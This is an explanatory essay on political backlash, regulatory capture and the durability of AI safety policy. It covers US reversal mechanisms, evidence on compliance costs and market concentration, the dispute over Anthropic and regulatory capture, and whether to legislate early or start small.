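# Political backlash against safety rules and the durability of AI risk policy

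## What backlash, reversal and durability mean

Governments adopt rules to make a technology safer, and later governments sometimes undo them. This has already happened with artificial intelligence (AI). President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the safe development of AI in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict safety bill for the most capable AI models in September 2024 and signed a milder one a year later. Critics had called both the order and the vetoed bill a threat to innovation, but the revocation removed an existing rule, while California ended up with a new one.

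Backlash is resistance to a policy. Reversal is the undoing of a rule that a government has enacted. Durability is how long a rule stays in force and officials keep applying it, especially once its opponents hold office. Fierce backlash does not always lead to reversal, and a government can reverse a rule that met little public opposition.

### Backlash

In *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik defines a backlash as widely noticed resistance to an actual or attempted policy change. Voters, organised groups and politicians can all lead one. Because attempted changes count, the definition includes campaigns against bills that never pass, such as the cap-and-trade climate bill of the Obama years. Patashnik also finds that most backlashes combine public anger with encouragement from elites.

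*Countermobilization* (Patashnik, 2023) traces the anger behind backlash to the policies themselves, which impose losses, overreach, or disturb arrangements that people value. According to SoRelle's (2025) review of the book, the theory holds that an aggrieved group also needs the means to organise and an opportunity to be heard, which the many entry points of American government tend to supply.

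The Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010, met all these conditions. It obliged people to buy insurance or pay a penalty, it affected doctors, hospitals and older people who were already well organised, and the Republican Party saw votes in opposing it. In Trending Globally's *How backlash came to define American politics* (2024), a podcast interview, Patashnik credits the backlash with helping Republicans to gain more than 60 seats in the House of Representatives in 2010. They later removed some of the provisions they most disliked but never repealed the law, and their attempts to do so set off a backlash of their own. Some other rules have not survived backlash. In the 1970s a federal rule required new cars to have a device that stopped them from starting until drivers had buckled their seat belts. American drivers objected, and Congress ended the requirement in 1974.

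To see whether backlash has become more common, Patashnik coded 1,932 New York Times articles on domestic policy from 1960 to 2019 that used the word "backlash". The years with the most articles were 1964 (171), 1966 (131) and 2017 (102). Coverage in the 1960s was largely about civil rights, but by the 2010s it had spread to many other issues, including health care, trade and immigration. The large majority of episodes with a clear political direction were conservative. Because the data track one newspaper's use of one word, they measure attention better than the strength of opposition, and they don't show how often backlash leads to repeal.

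SoRelle thinks the definition is too broad. Groups that stand to lose money from a policy always lobby against it, and calling this backlash may add little to what older theories of interest groups already explain. SoRelle would consider reserving the word for people who feel that a policy lowers their standing in society. That definition would be tidier, but it fits safety regulation poorly because it would exclude companies that fight a testing requirement over its cost. Such companies are among the most likely opponents of a safety rule.

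### Two accusations of capture

Opponents of a safety rule often call it regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes him as writing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". People use the term for two different complaints, which have opposite remedies.

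Those who make the entry-barrier charge say that a rule is so strict that established companies can afford to comply but newcomers cannot, which keeps competitors out. *Certified Safe* (2024) reports this worry about approval regulation, which would require developers of advanced AI to get a regulator's permission to go ahead. The concern is that large firms might successfully lobby for their own interests against smaller ones. If the charge is right, the natural remedy is to loosen or repeal the rule, or to exempt small firms from it.

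The captured-regulator charge is that a regulator is too lenient because it has come to serve the industry it oversees. The remedy in this case is a tighter rule or a more independent regulator. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call this kind of capture corrosive and think it is probably now considerably more common than industry efforts to expand regulation. The two editors drew this judgement from case studies, most of them American, not from a count of cases.

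American history has an example of each kind of "capture". In the 1970s critics accused the Civil Aeronautics Board of running a cartel for the existing airlines, and Congress deregulated the industry and eventually closed the board. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, critics accused the Minerals Management Service of acting as a rubber stamp for BP, and the Interior Department broke up the agency and replaced it. Evidence for one charge can count against the other. If large AI developers lobby to soften a bill, that supports the suspicion of corrosive capture but makes it somewhat less likely that they wanted the bill in order to keep out competitors.

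Suppose someone does prove capture. Does the rule then deserve repeal? Moss and Carpenter say only sometimes, and they put the condition in a simple formula. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, *C* the loss that capture causes, and *η* the smallest net benefit that would make the policy worth having. Capture is "strong", and justifies removing or wholly replacing the regulation, only when

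*B* − *K* − *C* < *η*.

If a hypothetical rule has benefits of 100 and costs of 60, and *η* is zero, capture would have to destroy more than 40 in value before the public would be better off without the rule. Capture that destroys less is "weak" and calls for repair. Nobody can measure these quantities for an AI law, so the formula will not settle a dispute, but it does show that "industry influenced this rule" and "this rule should go" are separate claims.

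Claims that an industry influenced policy need more evidence than they usually get. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) ask for an account of the public interest that critics could in principle refute, and for evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that an industry gains from a rule falls far short of this standard.

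### Forms of reversal

Repeal is the most obvious form of reversal, but it is not always the most important. In April 2025 the US Department of Energy rescinded a regulation on shower head water flow. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) notes that this changed little in practice, because virtually all shower heads on sale already met the standard. A government can do more to reverse a rule by keeping it and delaying its deadlines. In July 2025, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) extended the deadlines for oil and gas sites to meet methane limits.

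Weakening removes part of a rule and keeps the rest. The Justice Department did this in December 2025, when it removed the parts of its civil rights regulations that covered discriminatory effects but kept the ban on intentional discrimination. Replacement substitutes a new rule for the old one, and one can tell how much of the old rule survives only by comparing the two texts. Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces a state law, which may stay in the state's code but has no force.

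Non-enforcement is the least visible form of reversal. Congress can forbid an agency to spend money on enforcing a regulation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024), the regulation remains legally in effect while the funding ban lasts, usually until the end of the fiscal year. An agency can also stop bringing cases without a vote or an announcement. Any count of formal repeals will therefore understate how much governments undo.

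A vetoed bill, such as California's 2024 bill, counts as a defeat rather than a reversal because it never became law. Most bills in any legislature fail, so counting each failure as a reversal would make rules look far more fragile than they are. Opponents can defeat a bill by winning at one point in the process, such as a committee or a governor's desk, but to reverse a law they must usually win at all of them. Postponing or repealing a law that has passed but not yet taken effect does count as a reversal, since the legislature has already made its decision.

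### What it takes to undo each kind of rule

How hard a rule is to reverse depends heavily on its legal form. In the United States, a federal statute is the hardest to undo, whether it is good or bad. Unless a court strikes it down, reversing it takes another statute. Both chambers of Congress must pass the same text, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber.

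Agency regulations rank one level below statutes. The Administrative Procedure Act defines rulemaking to include amending and repealing rules, so an agency must generally follow the same steps to repeal a rule as to make one. It publishes a proposal, takes public comments, considers them and answers the significant ones, and issues a final rule, which in most cases takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. The White House reviews significant rules during this process, and opponents can sue once a rule is final. These steps don't protect unfinished rules, which a new president can freeze on the first day in office, or guidance documents, which an agency can usually withdraw without asking for comments.

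Congress can cancel recent regulations faster under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which requires a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature. A cancelled rule is treated as if it had never taken effect, and the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same". Congress has only a short time to act, but it can cancel rules from the last months of the previous administration, so those rules are the most exposed. Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act* reports that Congress had used the law against 42 rules by December 2025.

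Agencies have also used an exception in the Administrative Procedure Act that lets them skip prior comment for "good cause", which courts have treated as something close to an emergency power. The EPA relied on it for its methane delay, and the new deadlines applied at once. Environmental groups sued, but the agency issued a final version of the rule in December 2025, and the court then dismissed the challenge to the first version as moot without deciding whether skipping comment was lawful. In a similar case on iron and steel plants, the court joined the two challenges and heard argument in May 2026. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a Union of Concerned Scientists count that the administration skipped notice and comment for about 31 per cent of its final rules between 20 January and 31 July 2025. Some of those rules surely qualified for an exception, and the count has no baseline from earlier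 presidencies. Still, the methane case shows that a government can give an industry months of relief before any judge reviews the procedure.

Executive orders have much less protection. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, writes that a later president can generally revoke or modify any earlier order without a comment period or vote. Congress can make an order last by writing it into a statute, and regulations that agencies adopted because of an order must be repealed separately. An order may also survive for decades if no president wants to revoke it. For example, the procedure for issuing executive orders comes from an order that John F. Kennedy signed in 1962, which later presidents have amended and kept.

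A company can undo a voluntary commitment, such as a promise to test its AI models before release, without any legal act. It can rewrite its policy or stop following it. Its reputation may suffer, and it may face a claim for deceiving customers if it keeps advertising a practice it has dropped, but normally nobody can compel it to keep the promise.

A European Union (EU) regulation applies directly in every member state. Amending one normally takes a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, so a change of government in a single country cannot undo a regulation. If the three institutions agree, they can weaken a regulation as easily as they can strengthen it.

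### Policy feedback

A rule's legal form determines how hard it is to undo. Whether anyone wants to make that effort depends on politics, which the rule itself changes. Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the effect an adopted policy has on the later strength of its supporters and opponents. Patashnik (2019), in *Limiting Policy Backlash*, traces the idea to E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics".

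Feedback can strengthen support for a policy. Social Security, the American federal pension, gave older people income and free time, and they became more active in politics. Interest groups organised them, the officials who ran the programme lobbied for it, and workers planned their retirement around it. Each of these made cuts harder to propose. Entrenchment is this process, deliberate or not, by which a policy becomes hard to undo.

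Feedback can also be self-undermining, when a policy creates or strengthens its own opponents. The EU's support for biofuels began with a broad coalition of farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups. As the effects on land use and food prices became clearer, part of the coalition turned against the policy, and the EU reduced its support without ending it. Patashnik treats backlash as the extreme case of this kind of feedback. Backlash does not always reverse a policy, but it shapes later disputes over it. Some policies produce little feedback of either kind. Jacobs and Mettler stress in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* that feedback effects do not always occur and that other forces can offset them.

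Patashnik argues that policies with diffuse beneficiaries are especially vulnerable, because those who gain have much less reason to organise than those who pay. Safety rules have this problem, since someone who escapes an accident thanks to a rule will rarely know it, let alone join a group to defend the rule. The most motivated defenders may be companies that have already paid to comply. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed this with the American standard for cotton dust in workplaces. Large firms stopped asking for changes to the standard once they had met it. He presumed this was because the capital cost now kept newcomers out.

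Carpenter and Moss reply that the same calm could come from inertia, from the obstacles to changing any American rule, or from broad public support. Large firms would stop fighting a rule they had already paid to comply with if the entry-barrier charge were true, but they would also do so under ordinary supportive feedback. Telling the two apart requires evidence of what the firms wanted and did, starting from when officials were still writing the rule.

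## The argument that safety rules protect incumbents

The entry-barrier charge rests on an economic argument. Complying with a rule has fixed costs, which a company must pay whatever its size. These costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue, so they push some small companies out of the market and discourage others from entering. Some incumbents lobby for strict rules because they expect their rivals to suffer more than they do. Critics who make this argument conclude that legislators should narrow or repeal such rules. R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent* uses this reasoning to explain why large crypto exchanges call for licensing and technology companies call for AI regulation.

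The argument is strongest when made without accusing anyone of lying about safety. Even if a hazard is real and a rule's supporters are sincere, the rule may leave the market to a few large companies.

### Stigler's theory and Yandle's bootleggers

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that politically powerful industries have reason to prefer control over entry to cash subsidies, because new entrants would claim a share of any subsidy, whereas restricting entry keeps the gains with existing firms. He predicted that every industry with enough political power would seek such control. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking companies fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 16,000 in 1959, although the industry's freight traffic grew greatly. Industries can win these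 favours because each voter loses too little to make learning about them worthwhile, while the industry can offer politicians votes and money.

Stigler's statistical evidence was mixed. He tried to predict when each state began to license occupations such as barbers and pharmacists, and conceded that the results were "not robust". Most of his examples are licences, quotas and price controls, which limit competition directly, whereas a testing requirement for AI models would limit it only as a side effect. Some of his evidence also shows regulation favouring small firms. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4 per cent of their daily oil use and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Stigler thought this typical of regulated industries with many firms, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

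The economist Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), applied similar reasoning to rules with a public purpose. When Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government, he expected companies to complain about the costly ones, but some feared that he would get rid of them. He compared these companies to bootleggers, who support laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays because the laws remove their legal competition. Baptists support the same laws on moral grounds and lobby for them openly. In the AI version of the argument, safety advocates are the Baptists and large developers are the bootleggers.

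Yandle expected full deregulation to be rare because both bootleggers and Baptists defend the rule, and he thought reform would usually have to wait for something like a new technology to upset the arrangement. If a safety rule really protects incumbents, then, they should help keep it in force, an implication that people who make the charge tend to overlook. A quick repeal supported by the largest companies would count against the charge. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude". One difficulty is that a company that honestly agrees with the Baptists will lobby for the same law as a bootlegger.

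### A worked example

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to test its models, keep records and hire an auditor, which costs each developer $2 million a year regardless of size. A large developer with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.02 per cent of it on compliance, while a small developer with revenue of $20 million spends 10 per cent. If the small developer previously made a profit of 8 per cent, or $1.6 million, it now loses $400,000 a year and will probably close or sell itself.

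The large developer may gain from the law. Suppose five such small companies close and it picks up half of their combined sales of $100 million. If it keeps 20 per cent of the new sales as profit, it earns an extra $10 million. After paying $2 million for compliance, it is $8 million better off, so it would have a good commercial reason to support the law.

If a one-line exemption covers every developer with revenue below $100 million, the five small companies pay nothing and stay in business. The large developer still pays its $2 million but gains no customers, so it no longer has a reason to lobby for the law, at least as a way to get rid of these rivals.

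Exemptions can also discourage companies from growing past the revenue threshold. A developer just below $100 million in revenue owes the full $2 million as soon as it crosses it. At a profit margin of 20 per cent, it needs another $10 million in sales to cover that cost, so it may prefer to stay small. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* makes the same objection to size-based relief in general. Legislators could reduce this effect by phasing duties in as a company grows.

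### What compliance costs do in practice

Economists disagree about how the burden of regulation varies with firm size. *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023) used machine learning on regulatory documents to estimate compliance costs in the United States from 1970 to 2018. The Center for Freedom and Prosperity, which opposes heavy regulation, quotes the paper's main figures. Small firms faced average costs of $9,093 per employee, compared with $5,246 for large firms. When regulatory costs doubled, the number of small firms' establishments fell by 1.4 per cent and the number of large firms' establishments rose by 1.2 per cent. The direction of these effects fits the argument, but they are small for a doubling of costs.

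Other economists found a different pattern when they measured how much American firms pay workers to carry out compliance tasks. They report in Fortune (2024) that firms with around 500 employees spend about 47 per cent more per employee than small firms and 18 per cent more than large ones, which means large firms spend more per employee than small ones. The pattern arises partly because some rules apply only to firms above a certain size. If AI laws have the same effect, the developer most at risk may be a mid-sized challenger that is too large for the exemptions but cannot yet spread its costs as widely as the leaders.

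The best-studied recent example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It applies to any company that processes the personal data of EU residents, wherever the company is based. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied its effect on the vendors that supply websites with advertising, hosting, audience measurement and similar services. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 leading websites as if from France and recorded which vendors each site used.

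One week after enforcement began, the number of links between websites and vendors had fallen by 15 per cent. Concentration in the vendor market had risen by 17 per cent, because websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook. By the end of the year both measures had returned to their earlier levels overall, but in advertising, which regulators had scrutinised most, vendor use was still 6 per cent lower and concentration 6.3 per cent higher.

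The recovery is hard to interpret. Vendor use had been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group. Regulators also issued few fines in 2018, so websites may have relaxed once they saw little enforcement. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, which followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months, also found that concentration rose, with Google gaining market share while most firms lost it. In both studies, the websites chose which vendors to keep. If they saw large vendors as the safer legal choice, they might still have dropped small vendors that were exempt from paperwork.

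The effect on phone apps was larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when GDPR took effect, and the entry rate of new apps fell by 47.2 per cent. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven reported removing an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had developed an app but decided not to launch it.

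Most of the harm came from the loss of apps that were never released. The apps that left the market had very little usage, according to the abstract of a later University of Cambridge talk, *GDPR and the lost generation of innovative apps*. But developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, and the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues use a model of the market to estimate that GDPR will reduce consumer surplus, the value that users get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32 per cent in the long run. This estimate leaves out the value of privacy, which the law was meant to protect. Apps did become less intrusive, although this trend had already begun.

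These results support the claim that regulation can drive out small companies and deter new ones. They probably overstate the effect of a fixed compliance cost alone, since GDPR also restricted the use of personal data in advertising and so reduced many developers' revenue. GDPR also applied to very small companies, which a law for the most capable AI models need not do. None of these studies was designed to show that Google or Facebook had wanted GDPR.

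### Whether large companies ask for strict rules

*Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) tests the claim about lobbying directly. In its model, a rule that raises every firm's fixed costs drives the least productive firms out of the market, and the largest survivors gain more from reduced competition than they lose in costs. If the rule raises only the cost of each unit sold, large firms gain nothing and have no reason to support it.

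They then selected 127,850 American lobbying reports from 1999 to 2020 that dealt with relevant regulations and came from companies with public financial data. After classifying 3,086 reports by hand, they trained a program to sort the rest by whether the company wanted stricter or looser rules. In a later article, Macedoni and Weinberger report that a company at the 75th percentile of sales is 12 percentage points more likely to support strict rules than one at the 25th. The relationship was stronger in concentrated industries and where compliance costs were mainly fixed.

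People who make this argument often cite the American tobacco law of 2009, which imposed testing, reporting and advertising requirements on cigarette makers. Philip Morris, the dominant company, supported it, while smaller rivals such as R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it. Critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

The general finding is plausible, but the data have gaps. Nearly three quarters of the reports contained no clear position. Among those that did, the hand-classified sample had nearly four supporters of stricter rules for every opponent, while one version of the program found about thirty. Macedoni and Weinberger checked a separate sample by hand and found no systematic bias, but the difference is large enough that the program may have missed some opposition. The topics include intellectual property and trade as well as safety. Most of the companies are public, so the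 comparison provides little evidence about start-ups. Among companies of similar size, those with heavy physical investment and debt tended to oppose strict rules, so size does not fully explain companies' positions.

Carpenter and Moss suspect that companies find it easier to unite behind deregulation than behind entry barriers. Deregulation can lower costs for a whole industry, whereas a barrier helps some firms at the expense of others. AI companies have not united behind strict rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's vetoed 2024 bill, and Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back SB 53, the milder law that Newsom signed in 2025. If these bills had mainly burdened small rivals with fixed costs, the richest companies should have supported them most strongly.

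### The charge against Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the main target of this charge in AI. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, responded to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also mainly blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

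Sacks later put less weight on motive. On the *All-In* podcast of 27 March 2026, quoted by the conservative site MRC Free Speech America, he said that Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release models or sell AI chips. He allowed that the company might have ideological reasons, but he still considered the policy regulatory capture because licensing "plays into the hands of the big companies" and protects them with "moats" against newcomers.

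This second version is easier to defend, but it makes no claim about intent, so it is no longer a charge of capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. If Anthropic supports licensing because it believes AI is dangerous, Sacks has identified a possible drawback of licensing rather than a corrupt process. That drawback is a reason to design the rule differently or reject it.

Venture investors have made broader claims. According to the same site, Marc Andreessen said that the Biden administration planned to block AI start-ups and leave two or three companies under tight government control. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In* that people he trusted had heard Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied it. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026)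 describes the argument that followed. Amodei defended his company's approach to regulation in a long post on X. Sacks responded by comparing an AI regulator to the DMV, the state offices that license American drivers, and warning of "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Sacks added that Amodei thought frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while he himself thought it "too powerful to centralize".

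In his post, Amodei had written that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading AI companies and favour smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. Such limits are a good answer to the simple fixed-cost argument, as the worked example shows. Amodei also said that AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway, because powerful models need so much computing power. If so, a few million dollars in compliance costs will rarely decide whether a company can compete at the frontier. A long wait for approval could be more serious, especially for a challenger that is running out of money.

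The case of open-weight models is harder for Anthropic. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run or modify the model. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that these developers often cannot monitor how people use their models, and cannot guarantee that safeguards will stay in place, because users can remove them. A law that required either would exclude open-weight models even if their developers were rich, and an exemption for small developers would not help large ones. Ball thinks the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweigh their added risks for now, but that this could change. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models and also address their specific risks, but legislators may have to choose between imposing some duties and allowing open-weight models.

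To show capture under Carpenter and Moss's tests, critics would first need an account of the public interest, but Sacks and Amodei disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, which is the central fact here. Critics would then have to show that Anthropic's efforts moved policy away from the public interest. Anthropic has publicly supported SB 53, but that alone does not show that the law is worse than it would otherwise have been.

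There is little evidence about Anthropic's intent. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judges from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", but this is one journalist's impression. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, quoted by Albergotti, accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried but argues that the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem. Carpenter and Moss caution against inferring capture from such a benefit, citing the economist Roger Noll's warning that almost any regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. They consider the proof incomplete even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, perhaps the clearest American case in their view. The charge that Anthropic is engaged in capture remains unproven on the public record.

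### Whether protection justifies repeal

A rule that helps incumbents can still be worth keeping, as the formula for strong capture implies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that the economist Sam Peltzman, who otherwise defends much of Stigler's theory, allows for this possibility. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can afford it more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their costs led many small banks to leave the market. In both cases, one has to weigh the loss of competition against the gain in safety.

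Kahn similarly argues that food safety and labour rules probably favour large restaurant chains and somewhat limit the number of restaurants, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000, and he thinks the public is clearly better off with the rules. The analogy is imperfect because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and a city can support thousands of restaurants. If a rule removed one of only five serious AI developers, it could reduce competition much more than the loss of one restaurant would.

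When a rule's main problem is its effect on small companies, narrowing it is usually better than repealing it. But it is hard to set the right cutoff in a field that changes this fast. Ball expects a capability that is expensive today to cost roughly a tenth as much within about a year. A fixed compute threshold may therefore come to cover small companies that cannot afford to comply. If legislators keep raising the threshold to exempt those companies, the law will stop covering models once considered dangerous enough to regulate, even though many more people will be able to build them.

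## Two strategies for those who want the rules: legislate early or start small

People who want AI safety rules disagree about what to learn from the backlash so far. Some want to pass binding laws while public attention is high, because a law is hard to repeal and may gain supporters once it is in force. Others think an ambitious law with weak support mainly gives its opponents a reason to organise. They would start with modest duties that a broad coalition can accept, and keep stronger proposals ready for a better moment.

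### The case for legislating early

The case for legislating early draws on the theory of policy feedback, which the political scientist Paul Pierson did much to develop in the 1990s. In Pierson's account, as in the Social Security example, a policy can turn officials and beneficiaries into its defenders. People and companies also make commitments because of the policy, such as training for a job or building a plant, and would lose out if it changed. As these commitments accumulate, the policy becomes harder to reverse, an effect Pierson calls "lock-in".

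American pensions for Union veterans of the Civil War are an early example. The Bureau of Pensions grew into one of the largest federal agencies. As benefits expanded, more veterans joined the Grand Army of the Republic, which set up a committee in Washington to lobby for pensions. But politicians used the pensions for patronage, which weakened support for both veterans' pensions and a general old-age pension.

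A young programme may have to rely on its own staff to defend it. Social Security met strong opposition during the Second World War, before it had many pensioners, and the officials who ran it helped protect it from cuts. An AI safety law would probably need similar help, because its beneficiaries are hard to organise.

After explaining how feedback works, Pierson edited a journal issue with Jacob Hacker for the American Academy of Political and Social Science in which researchers advised policymakers on how to use it deliberately. A memo from Yale University in EconoFact (2021) similarly recommends choosing policies that policymakers can entrench and later expand, though the available steps will often be smaller than they would like. The theory therefore does not always favour the most ambitious bill.

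Several arguments for early AI rules hold that the chance to pass them may not last. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after his veto, argues that early choices shape later outcomes and that policy windows "do not remain open indefinitely". Koji Flynn-Do, whose group had supported the vetoed bill, also told CalMatters that the window might close soon. In the AI Now Institute's *The GOP Bill That Would Unleash AI Is Getting Closer to Passing*, Amba Kak draws the lesson from social media that regulation becomes close to impossible once harmful business models have entrenched themselves. Kak is in effect applying the idea of lock-in to the industry, where companies and their customers make commitments while legislators wait.

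These are good reasons not to miss an opportunity, but they don't show that a law passed in time will last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) comes closer to claiming that, arguing that early AI governance creates network effects: registries of computing power make monitoring possible, safety standards attract talent and investment, and international agreements give countries a framework for cooperation. One of its examples is the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. That example was already weak when the paper appeared. Whittlestone points out in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that the equivalent summit in Paris in early 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and that US Vice President JD Vance told attendees he had not come to talk about AI safety.

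Early laws need not be strict. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects to demands that governments wait for strong evidence of harm before regulating. Defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s used such demands to delay regulation. But the first rules the paper recommends would help governments find and study risks, and it lists 15 goals for doing so.

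### The case for starting small

Feedback can also work against a policy. In *Policy Feedback and Policy Change*, Jacobs and Weaver (2010) argued that negative feedback is probably very common, although most research had emphasised positive feedback. They later described three ways in which a policy can undermine itself. It can impose unexpected losses on groups that are already organised. Ambitious politicians can draw attention to the losses it has caused voters, who tend to mind losses more than they value gains. New alternatives can appear, so that dropping the policy no longer means restoring the old situation.

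An AI testing law could run into all of these. Suppose legislators write it for a handful of large developers, but it turns out to cover university laboratories that modify those developers' models. Universities already have lobbyists who can oppose it. A candidate can campaign on a cancelled medical project, and wavering legislators can instead vote for a rival bill that relies only on liability.

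Patashnik suggests eight ways to limit backlash. Some concern taxes and have little bearing on AI, but others apply fairly well. Supporters can assess the risk of backlash while designing a policy, avoid unknowingly threatening a group's identity or status, divide opponents whose interests differ, and win over some politicians from the other party. Patashnik also advises making a programme more redistributive only after it is well established. The closest equivalent for AI might be a light reporting duty that legislators tighten once companies are used to it. He expects these steps to improve a policy's odds, but not to remove all opposition.

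The most developed version of this argument for AI comes from Anton Leicht, a policy writer now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), he reviewed two years of campaigning and found mostly failures and precarious achievements. He argued that a law against future dangers imposes paperwork at once, while its benefits come later and few people notice them. Advocates also have to describe frightening scenarios to win support for such a law. Some had stressed that AI could help people make pathogens, and they lost credibility when evidence suggested that the risk from the models of the time was limited.

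Leicht thought the fight over California's vetoed bill did further damage by leaving behind a "galvanized opposition". He expected its members to be more effective next time because they now knew one another and which arguments worked. He would have spent the early years building public bodies such as the AI safety institutes, which test models and advise governments. These had met little resistance, and their recommendations would carry weight when a later opportunity to regulate came. But they are also vulnerable to politics. Leicht noted that the American institute's power was in danger because it depended on Biden's executive order, which was itself under threat.

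In February 2025, Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* warned against "poisoned wins", victories that do the movement more harm than good. If a broad state AI law drove three start-ups away, opponents would blame safety advocates, even if the advocates had cared about only one clause. Leicht listed another large fight in the California legislature among the temptations.

Leicht also doubted that anyone knew enough to write comprehensive rules. In *A Moving Target* (July 2025), Leicht described how the EU's AI Act fell behind the technology more than once while legislators were still working on it. They first concentrated on finished AI systems, but general-purpose models became the centre of the field. They then added a threshold based on training computation, but developers began to improve performance by using more computation when the model answers. Leicht still supported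 reporting duties, whistleblower protection and outside testing, since these make sense however the technology develops.

Whittlestone, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends that advocates draft blueprints now for regulation that is not yet politically possible, so that the plans are ready if an incident changes the mood. She would also have them keep making the public case for safety and pursue measures that governments want for other reasons, such as preparing for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

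In April 2026, Leicht argued in *Seductive Salience* that once an AI issue becomes a major public concern, policy on it depends more on the economy and the national mood than on the merits of a proposal. He therefore thinks that rules that need precision, which may include frontier safety rules, are better settled quietly. For issues that will become prominent anyway, such as lost jobs, he would circulate workable ideas before politicians commit to bad ones. Leicht admits that this delays the public's say, but argues that elected representatives should have a chance to produce something that voters can then judge.

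### The best objections to each strategy

Those who want to legislate early rely on evidence from a calmer period. Much of the research on policy feedback studied the welfare state in the postwar decades, when many Republicans accepted an active federal government. Conservatives made no effort to repeal Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, after Congress created it in 1965. Galvin and Thurston add in *The Democrats’ Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* that some policies never take hold and others unravel, so a party that passes a law may not gain the support it expects.

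But strong opposition isn't automatic either. According to SoRelle, Patashnik's book includes cases that provoked no backlash, including the government bailout of American savings and loan associations and the extension of welfare benefits to people with felony drug convictions. Neither policy seems obviously popular. It would therefore be a mistake to drop a strong bill just because a campaign against it is imaginable.

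Starting small is also risky, because lock-in protects a weak law as readily as a good one, and a weak first law may block a stronger one. Companies that have built their compliance departments around a light reporting duty will not want to rebuild them. Legislators who have already voted for an AI safety law may feel they have dealt with the subject. A weak federal law could also preempt stricter state rules.

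Leicht recognises part of this problem. In *A Moving Target*, he wrote that calling AI the riskiest technology ever and then asking for minimal provisions is bad politics, because a politician who wants to lead on an issue needs a solution that matches the problem. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026), he added that advocates might end up supporting laws that "don't do much" and only confirm their reputation for backing any regulation at all.

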